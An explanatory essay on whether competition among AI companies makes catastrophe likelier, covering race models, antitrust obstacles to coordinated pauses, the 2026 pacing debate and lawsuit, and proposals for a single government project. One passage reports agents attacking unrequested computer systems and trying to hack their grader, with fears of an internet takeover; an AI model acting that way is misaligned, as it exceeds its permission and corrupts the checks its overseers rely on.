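A single AI company cannot easily threaten a government that can choose among several, so people who fear corporate power have good reason to want more competitors. But competition may also make a disaster more likely, for example by pushing a company to release a system it cannot control. A monopolist that spends three more months testing a model loses three months of sales, whereas a company with close rivals could lose its customers for good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, warns that companies that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. Each firm may then cut its safety work to avoid being overtaken, a pattern known as a race to the bottom.

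### One firm, two or five

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model of such a race. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be. Being more careful lowers a team's chance of finishing first but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins.

A simple model of a race, invented for illustration, shows why the number of firms might matter. Each of n firms chooses a speed s between 0 and 1. Its chance of winning is its speed divided by the combined speed of all the firms. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability s, so a winner with a speed of 0.3 has a 30% chance of causing one. A firm earns something only if it wins without causing a disaster.

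If two firms both run at a speed of 0.1, each has a 50% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Each therefore has a 45% chance of the prize. If one firm speeds up to 0.23, it wins about 70% of the time and avoids disaster in 77% of those cases, which raises its chance of the prize to 54%. Its rival then speeds up too. They stop when both reach one third, because neither can then gain by changing its own speed. Each then has a 33% chance of the prize, so both would have been better off staying at 0.1.

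The same reasoning works for any number of firms, n. A firm's expected payoff is its own s(1 − s) divided by the combined speed of all the firms. Its best speed is where the derivative of that payoff with respect to its own speed is zero. If all firms choose the same speed, this gives n(1 − 2s) = 1 − s, so s = (n − 1)/(2n − 1). A single firm wins at any speed above zero, so it goes as slowly as it can and the risk is close to zero. The chance of disaster is 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 44% with five, and it never reaches 50%, so most of the danger comes from adding the first rival.

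A real monopolist would be less patient, because its investors want returns and it does not bear all the harm an unsafe product does to other people.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more realistic model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of getting there first, while spending on safety slows it down but lowers the risk of what the economists call doom. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

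The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI. With more firms than that, they race even though each can expect to lose. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

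A firm may prefer that nobody build AGI and still be better off building it if others are, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a firm values a disaster at −100, and there is a 40% chance that its two rivals will cause one if it drops out. Dropping out is then worth −40. If the firm joins, the chance of disaster rises to 45%, but if there is no disaster, it has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 60. Joining is therefore worth about −34, which is better than dropping out.

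On this model, it makes sense for companies to warn of catastrophe while spending billions on AI, though critics such as Doctorow and Stoller find this suspicious. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because limits that apply to all of them would ease the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Governments may face the same trap. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could fail catastrophically. In Tan's model, ruin hits both countries whichever of them causes it, so it doesn't affect the choice between racing and waiting. Waiting becomes attractive again only if the country that causes the disaster bears enough of the harm alone.

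Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results on resources complicate the case for limiting computing power. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. But when there are few firms, it makes doom less likely, because they can do more safety work while they race. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase that risk. The researchers also find that a cautious public project can sometimes help. Although it adds a competitor, it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages the private firms to be more careful.

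### How much difference another company makes

Gan (2026) quantifies the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, but the numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan borrows the starting point from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three companies racing at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way.

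With two companies instead of three, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four or five, it rises to 81%, and goes no higher only because the companies are already putting 95% of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. These figures assume that an extra company adds no danger if everyone keeps to the same pace. If each company brings its own risk, companies may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, from one company to five.

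The 75% is an assumption, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size. Why the companies race is more informative still. When Gan keeps all three companies but makes the commercial prize independent of who arrives first, the chance of catastrophe drops to 12%, compared with 6% if the companies chose a single pace to maximise their joint payoff. In this scenario, having three companies is fairly safe as long as none of them gains customers by being early. The advantage of arriving first matters less if the danger is smaller to begin with. Starting from a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing that advantage closes 69% of the gap between racing and a joint pace, compared with 91% in the main scenario.

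If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would voluntarily slow to the joint pace, a result many opponents of monopoly would like. Gan doesn't expect this to work as well in practice, because companies would publish late, keep some research private, and give their findings to foreign rivals.

In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. One careful company can't do much alone. If it almost stops its research, its rivals slow down somewhat, but the risk is still 57%.

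### When rivals hold back

Polborn, one of the three economists behind the AGI model, had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) argues that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone less reckless, because a small advantage matters most when there are only two. With ten competitors, slightly loosening a system's safety limits is unlikely to change who wins.

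The toy example gives the opposite answer because in it losing is as bad as a disaster, and only the winner can cause a disaster. A firm with a small chance of winning therefore has little to lose by taking risks. In Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone, and a catastrophe is much worse than losing. A player that loosens its limits therefore has to count the whole increase in danger, even if it was probably going to lose anyway. Polborn's assumptions seem to better fit a disaster that any company's system could cause, while the toy example's seem to better fit one that only the first superintelligence could cause. In both models, one developer is safer than two, at least with respect to accidents.

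In the models so far, firms choose their speed or level of care once. Real companies can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the more capable firm moves further ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they pause without any agreement until safety research catches up. In between, either outcome is possible.

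This is fairly hopeful, but it requires each firm to know how great the danger is and what the other is doing. AI companies keep their best models to themselves for a while, so one can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

Openness about progress can also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger was greater when teams knew one another's capabilities, because close rivals cut corners to get ahead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this holds only when a small lead almost decides the race. Otherwise, public knowledge of capabilities makes everyone better off.

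*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental evidence about people who know they are behind. Online players competed in pairs and chose safe or unsafe actions in each round. A winner who had always played unsafe had a 60% chance of losing all their earnings. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. But only the winner risked this loss, so the game tests the temptation to gamble when behind, without the shared catastrophe that restrains the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

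Firms can also be too cautious. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms deciding whether to release a product now or test it first. In one case their model allows, with invented figures, the firms' products are so similar that both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55%. A year of testing would show whether they are safe. A safe product earns $100 million a year in total, while an unsafe one costs its makers $100 million in damages before they withdraw it.

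Over two years, each firm can expect $22.5 million if both test first. If only one releases immediately and keeps 90% of the market afterwards, it can expect $30.5 million and the other $4.5 million. So both release immediately and can expect $17.5 million each, whereas a monopolist would have tested first.

If testing is unreliable, however, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and see what happens. Then neither firm releases, or only one does, even though the two would earn more if both did. Choi and colleagues treat this as a failure too, because an early release teaches everyone whether the technology is safe. They assume that a firm can withdraw a bad product and stop the harm. If a disaster were irreversible, releasing too early would be a much worse mistake than waiting too long.

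### Counting the abuse of power

The analysis so far covers only accidents. Gan's model defines catastrophe as AI escaping human control and leaves out what a company does with its lead if the technology works. The toy example leaves this out too, which is why having only one firm looks so good in it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the winner might use its lead to take power. The chance is 50% if it has no rivals, 20% if it has one, and 5% if it has four. A good outcome now requires the winner to avoid disaster and then not take power.

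| Firms | Chance of disaster | Chance of abuse if no disaster | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | near 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 33% | 20% | 53% |
| Five | 44% | 5% | 53% |

One firm is no longer the best choice. But the differences are small, and other numbers would reverse the ranking. If a monopolist had only a 40% chance of abusing its lead, one firm would again be best, with a 60% chance of a good outcome. Two people can therefore both calculate correctly and still disagree, if one counts only accidents and recommends fewer companies while the other counts only abuse and recommends more.

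The table also assumes that any abuse of the technology comes from the winner. If every row included a 20% chance that a president seized power with systems from whichever companies existed, the chance of a good outcome would fall to 40%, 43% and 42%, and the ranking would stay the same.

But the possibility of seizing power could make accidents more likely. In these models, a disaster destroys everyone's prize, including the winner's, whereas a successful coup would make the prize much bigger. A company that hoped to control a government, or feared that a rival would, might therefore race harder than one that only wanted customers. In Gan's scenario, increasing the commercial prize from half to three quarters of what the companies have at stake raises the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%.

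### Can competition reward safety?

People who oppose monopolies can reply that the models leave out the ways a market punishes companies for dangerous products. Customers can leave, victims can sue, and a rival can advertise that its product is safer, as carmakers do with crash tests. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that the two goals are compatible if there are enforceable minimum standards and a market that rewards companies for exceeding them. Without such standards, it also predicts a race to the bottom.

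Anthropic has promoted the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer makes safety a selling point and its rivals have to match it. *Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that this sometimes works. Customers complain when a model proves untrustworthy. In one case, a chief executive promised on a Sunday that some fixes would arrive that day. Once one company solves such a problem, the others come under pressure to do the same.

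Customers are much better at noticing faults that affect them than faults that harm other people. A hospital will complain if a chatbot invents the dose of a drug, but it can't easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger attack a power station, and it might not pay extra to prevent that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace, and that much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

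*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives the reply some theoretical support. In the paper, businesses that build products on an AI model bear some of the cost when it is unsafe, so they want it to be safer. Competition among those businesses generally leads to more investment in safety. But they are the model maker's customers, so the result is a good argument for having many competing hospitals, banks and app developers, and little evidence about whether a fourth or fifth frontier AI company would make the technology safer.

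Liability could make companies take account of harm to third parties. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist should pay for half the harm if consumers gain as much from a safe product as the company earns. In that case the company receives only half the benefit, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it would hold back some products worth releasing.

When two companies compete, the right level of liability isn't enough, because each still gains by getting to market first. Choi and colleagues would also reduce that advantage and make the companies' systems less alike, though they doubt that governments have good tools for either. They think direct regulation of risky releases may be necessary. A company also can't lose more than everything it owns, so liability gives it no more financial reason to avoid a disaster that would cost the world ten times that amount than one that would cost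 exactly that amount.

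## Whether rival AI companies may agree to slow down

If competition pushes AI companies into risks that all of them would rather avoid, they could agree to slow down together. But antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to limit output, just as it bars them from fixing prices, because a shortage raises prices too. Two bakeries, for example, may not agree to bake less bread. A pacing agreement, in which AI companies promise one another to slow or pause the development of more capable models, looks much like an agreement to limit output. Enforcing antitrust law, as critics of monopoly want, may therefore prevent the agreements that many safety researchers want most.

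### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest US antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so Google would not break section 1 if it decided on its own to hold a model back for six months.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se (in themselves), and courts will not hear any justification for them. If four AI companies agreed to share a test that shows whether a model will help someone build a weapon, a court would ask how the agreement affected competition and what customers gained from it. If the same four agreed to charge $30 a month,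 the plaintiffs would need to prove only that the companies agreed.

Antitrust law usually treats agreements to limit output like price fixing. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause looks like such an agreement, since rivals would be promising to hold back new products, and that a court might condemn it without considering how dangerous those products were. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that limits on output are very likely to harm competition. But the Court did not automatically condemn the college sports association's limits on televised football, because a football league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things. It weighed the limits under the rule of reason, and the association still lost. An AI company could argue that its industry also needs some agreement to make an acceptable product, but this would be hard to prove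 after years of selling models without one.

Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The argument has some merit, since a client who picks the cheapest design for a bridge puts other people at risk too. The Court nevertheless called it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not ask a judge to make an exception for engineering.

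AI companies would make almost the same argument as the engineers. A shared safety test can survive the rule of reason because it promotes competition by helping customers compare products. A pause is harder to defend that way if its purpose is to suspend competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not their customers. But the engineers could also have pointed to harm to non-customers, such as people who drive over bridges, so the AI companies would have to rely mainly on the size of the harm.

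A company unsure whether an agreement is lawful must also consider the damages it could owe if a court rules against it. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, they would lose $240 million and could collect $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government has decided not to. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that this uncertainty discourages even cooperation that would probably be lawful. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, though the companies may also have been reluctant to show a rival an unfinished product.

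### Four versions of a pause

The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and find ways to reduce it, and work resumes once the models meet predefined safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions, which differ in what makes the companies stop.

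In the mildest version of a slowdown, only public pressure holds companies to it. Suppose one company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company announces this and stops, and each rival decides for itself whether to follow. Felstead sees little legal risk here because the companies have made no agreement. He also sees little benefit, and what happened in 2023 supports him. That year the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause on training the most capable models. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do pause without an agreement, but only if each can see the danger and what its rival is doing.

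If the companies instead sign a contract to pause whenever any of their models fails, the pause is more likely to hold, but the legal risk rises sharply because they have promised one another to restrict the supply of their products. Courts condemn that kind of promise per se.

As a compromise, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and tell everyone when to stop. Felstead considers this more defensible because the companies have made no direct promises to one another. But one company's failed test would still take another company's product off the market, as it would under a direct agreement.

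In the last version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to stop if a model fails. This largely removes the antitrust problem, because developers who obey a statute are not conspiring with each other.

In the two contractual versions, the terms that make a pause work also help to prove that the companies agreed to it. Each company needs a firm commitment from the others, notice when a model fails, a way to check that everyone has stopped, and a penalty for anyone who cheats. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to show the jury the documents that set out these terms. Companies that relied on an unspoken understanding would leave less evidence, but they would have no reason to trust one another.

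This is a serious problem if a court treats the pause as illegal per se, because proof of the agreement then decides the case. It matters less under the rule of reason, because a published contract that specifies which test results start and end the pause would be good evidence that the companies were not using safety as an excuse to sell less. No court has yet decided which standard applies to such an agreement between AI companies.

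OpenAI has had a promise of this kind in its charter for years. If another careful project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI says it will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that a promise to stop competing might count as OpenAI's own decision, but the other project would presumably have to consent to being helped, which would create an agreement. He doubts that OpenAI will ever act on the clause, since the charter does not define a careful project or specify how close to AGI it must be.

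### European law

Any pause would also have to satisfy other countries' laws, because frontier AI companies sell almost everywhere. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust* (2021) is an early article on how far cooperation between AI developers conflicts with competition law, mainly that of the European Union. It covers proposals ranging from joint safety research to sharing windfall profits.

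The EU's counterpart to section 1 is Article 101 of its founding treaty. Its wording is worse for a pause in one respect, because it expressly lists agreements that limit technical development among those it forbids. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies would say they were holding back a technology that endangered people, whereas the carmakers had held back one that protected them, but both are agreements to improve a product more slowly.

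In another respect, Article 101 is more permissive than section 1. It allows a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and the companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. A three-month pause after a failed test might qualify, but an indefinite pause by every frontier company probably would not, since little competition would be left. A pause is therefore easier to defend in Europe if some rivals stay out of it, but it would also do less for safety.

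Permission from Washington would not settle any of this. A company with an exemption from Congress could still face a fine in Brussels.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

The argument was mostly theoretical until June 4, 2026, when Anthropic published the essay "When AI Builds Itself". It was written by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute (Quartz, 2026). They warned that AI might soon design its own successors without human help. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, they wanted leading developers to be able to slow or pause their work so that society and safety research could keep up. Anthropic expected to pause if other leading developers did too and outsiders could verify it. They argued that a company that stopped alone would only change who was in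 front.

Felstead cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling about every four months. At that rate, a six-month pause would delay models that can complete tasks nearly three times as long. The pause would give safety researchers six more months to catch up, but customers would have to wait longer for the better models.

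Some people did not believe Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the essay appeared days after the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Critics had also long accused the company of "doom marketing", or boasting about its products by calling them dangerous.

A public statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive repeated the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to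 take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei admitted that some forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover certain conversations about safety.

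The idea of a waiver had already come up in Washington. Earlier in 2026, senators at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

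On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. They want triple damages for themselves and other customers, and a court order to stop the alleged conduct. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that the alleged harm is to the value of subscriptions. Someone who pays for Claude or ChatGPT every month is partly paying for future improvements.

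Stan describes a complaint that rests almost entirely on what executives said in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and they do not accuse the companies of inventing the danger. They also use the companies' request for a waiver as evidence against them, arguing that people don't ask permission for something they believe is already legal.

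That last inference is unfair. A cautious company might ask for a waiver because the law is unclear, and if courts treat such requests as admissions of guilt, companies will stop making them. The rest of the case has gaps too. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, but they could praise a rival's proposal without accepting it. Lehane confirmed that the companies were working together, which could mean anything from sharing test results to limiting how fast they develop AI. Only such a limit would clearly be the restraint that the plaintiffs describe. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their chatbots would have been without it. Still, Lehane's statement gives them more evidence than most plaintiffs have before they see any internal documents. No court had tested any of the case when Stan wrote, two days after the filing.

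The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or any agency to regulate AI. This is consistent with US law, which generally protects firms that lobby together, even for rules that would hurt their competitors. The suit therefore leaves open one way to slow down, through government regulation.

The Trump administration showed little interest in an exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for one. A moat is investors' slang for whatever protects a business from its competitors. Law360 calls this exemption broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one, so the administration may have been rejecting a larger request than his. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's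 chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed the White House accord on September 29. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The government was content for the companies to supervise themselves but did not want them to slow down.

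By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people. He also writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which seems to conflict with Anthropic's wish in June for the option to pause. The two positions are compatible if he means a general halt and Clark and Favaro meant a short one, but a court or legislator would need to know which Anthropic is asking for.

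On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, returned to the idea of an agreement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on which better models score lower. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words each time.

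Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit on predicting text and still make its model more capable through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan expected the limit to push companies to do this.

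Perplexity also has a legal drawback. A single number makes cheating easier to detect, but an agreement to limit perplexity would also limit product quality, giving a plaintiff a very clear restraint of trade to challenge. Kaplan took much less legal risk by publishing Anthropic's figures, because a company can disclose how good its models are without promising to stop improving them.

### An exemption, guidance, a statute or nothing

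With an exemption, the companies would know that a certain kind of agreement is lawful. Felstead suggests basing one on existing laws. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets courts weigh qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend it to pauses that begin when a model shows a specific danger, last for a limited time and include a review. Another template is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which explicitly allows companies to exchange information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law.

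An amendment that only moved pauses to the rule of reason would leave the companies subject to the engineers' case, in which the Court refused to count public safety as a benefit. Congress would also have to tell judges to count it, or say outright that such a pause is legal. Congress did the latter for cyber threats in the 2015 act, but letting companies warn one another of an attack is a much smaller step than letting them hold back their products.

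People who favour an exemption have to believe that the companies are mostly sincere, or at least that a narrowly drafted exemption would restrain those that aren't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A slower race tends to favour whoever is ahead. But the chief executive's essay also committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators before anyone else had, which the company didn't need to do if it only wanted to keep its lead.

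Official guidance requires less trust than an exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines in 2000 on collaboration between competitors that described arrangements they were unlikely to challenge, but withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so he may be friendlier to guidance than to an exemption. On February 23, 2026, the two agencies asked the public whether to write new guidelines. A former FTC general counsel called the inquiry timely in a comment published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Several respondents wanted protection for safety work between AI companies.

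*AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, reports what antitrust experts said in November when asked whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed an exemption, but many would still welcome guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company how it views a particular plan. One expert warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that agencies should not weigh safety against competition, because they have no expertise in it and would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. The Chamber published selected answers and no tally, so the survey is more useful for its arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

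Guidance covers only what federal officials will do. A favorable letter from the Justice Department might influence a judge, but it would not bind the states, and it could not have stopped the four consumers in *Buist* from suing. Guidance is probably enough for shared tests and incident reports, which have a good chance under the rule of reason anyway, but it would give companies little protection if they agreed to a pause.

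A statute that orders companies to stop when a model crosses a dangerous threshold would protect them from everyone. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Nobody would have to judge the companies' motives to apply it, because a company that secretly wants a cartel would have to obey the same rule as one that is honestly frightened. Motives would still matter while Congress was writing the rule, because the companies would lobby over where to set the threshold.

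Some critics of monopoly oppose any antitrust exemption for the AI companies. Hanley and Rao consider the request for one a ruse, and would rather structure safety talks under existing law until there is "real leadership" in Washington. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that companies can share safety information without colluding, and that a permitted cartel would escape the pressure that lawsuits normally put on makers of dangerous products. She thinks the companies want special rules partly because immunity is worth trillions of dollars to them, and partly because they developed in an internet industry that Congress had shielded from liability for thirty years.

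Teachout is right about sharing information, at least if the companies are careful about what they share. ProMarket warns that even an alliance formed to exchange sensitive information and best practices could violate section 1. Teachout's faith in liability is harder to accept. She predicts that nobody will invest in a company that tells investors its product may destroy civilisation. But investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's shares in November, after its chief executive had spent much of September describing how badly AI might go wrong.

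### How much of the conflict can go away

A good part of the conflict between antitrust and safety comes from uncertainty that better drafting could remove. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint testing, information sharing and resource pooling as ways for companies to reduce the danger together. None of these requires companies to sell less. A company can also bring in outside evaluators on its own, as Anthropic did. An agency could confirm in a few pages that such steps are allowed, and people worried about monopoly would lose little.

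A binding pause would conflict with antitrust law, because the companies would be promising not to outdo one another, and the law exists to stop rivals from making that promise. The agreement would also make them less accountable, even if every executive who signed it was sincere. Today a customer who thinks one company is moving too slowly can switch to a faster one. If all the leading companies agreed on a pace, customers could not switch, and neither they nor people who thought the pace was still reckless could demand reasons from those who set it. Amodei himself writes that society must have a say in how AI is used.

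Government permission would solve only part of this problem. If the Justice Department tolerated a pause but could prosecute it at any time, the companies would have a strong reason to please the president, whose lawyers could change their minds and turn a lawful safety measure into a case for triple damages. For anyone who fears a partnership between a president and the leading AI companies, this would be worse than a statute under which a judge could order the companies to stop and Congress could let them start again.

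## Whether one controlled project is safer than many

A pacing agreement would leave AI companies as rivals and rely on each to keep its promise. A government could instead merge them into a single project, with one authority running all frontier AI development in a country or an alliance, so no domestic rival could overtake it. Supporters think superintelligence is too dangerous to leave to private companies, while opponents think a single project would give one chain of command what a coup leader needs.

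### The case for one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known defence of a government project in *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, whether or not people supported it. AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through defence contracts like Boeing's, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

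Aschenbrenner also thinks the government should be in charge, because if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever built, the head of a private company that has it might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that democracies put their weapons under elected leaders, who have been restrained for centuries by courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders. The special arrangements for governing AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to OpenAI's board crisis in 2023. He adds that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by letting private companies have their own. This is a fair challenge to the view that rival AI companies would restrain a president.

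He also thinks a merged project would be easier to guard, because private companies cannot withstand a determined foreign intelligence service. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, gets the full result of that training. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, relays a former OpenAI researcher's account of two security flaws at the company. One could expose the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out unnoticed. The researcher said both went unfixed for months. This is one anonymous account, and OpenAI may have fixed the flaws since.

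Aschenbrenner's remaining argument is that a single project would be safer. If it were nine months ahead of China, it could stop for three months when its tests looked worrying. Five companies would need a pacing agreement to do the same, which would carry an antitrust risk that a single organisation would avoid.

Some critics of corporate power want government ownership too. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs cannot be trusted with a weapon of mass destruction. He and Aschenbrenner otherwise have little in common, but both would respond to the danger of private companies by giving the state more power.

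### What a merger would do to the race

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect that merging the companies' projects would reduce racing at home, but they are not sure by how much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and a government capable of merging the companies could perhaps regulate them instead. A merger would also remove the pressure on companies to look more careful than their rivals and to find fault with one another's systems.

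Merging the American projects could lengthen or shorten their lead over China. In an invented example, American companies would reach superintelligence in 24 months and China in 30. If pooling their chips cut the American time to 18 months, the lead would grow from six months to twelve, and the merged project could spend most of a year on safety and still finish first. But if China responded with its own merger and cut its time to 22 months, the American lead would shrink to four. Hadshar and Davidson also mention that a government project might be bureaucratic, that China might blockade Taiwan to slow the project, and that politicians who had promoted it as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

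A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money for security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more employees to bribe than the separate companies had. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several projects.

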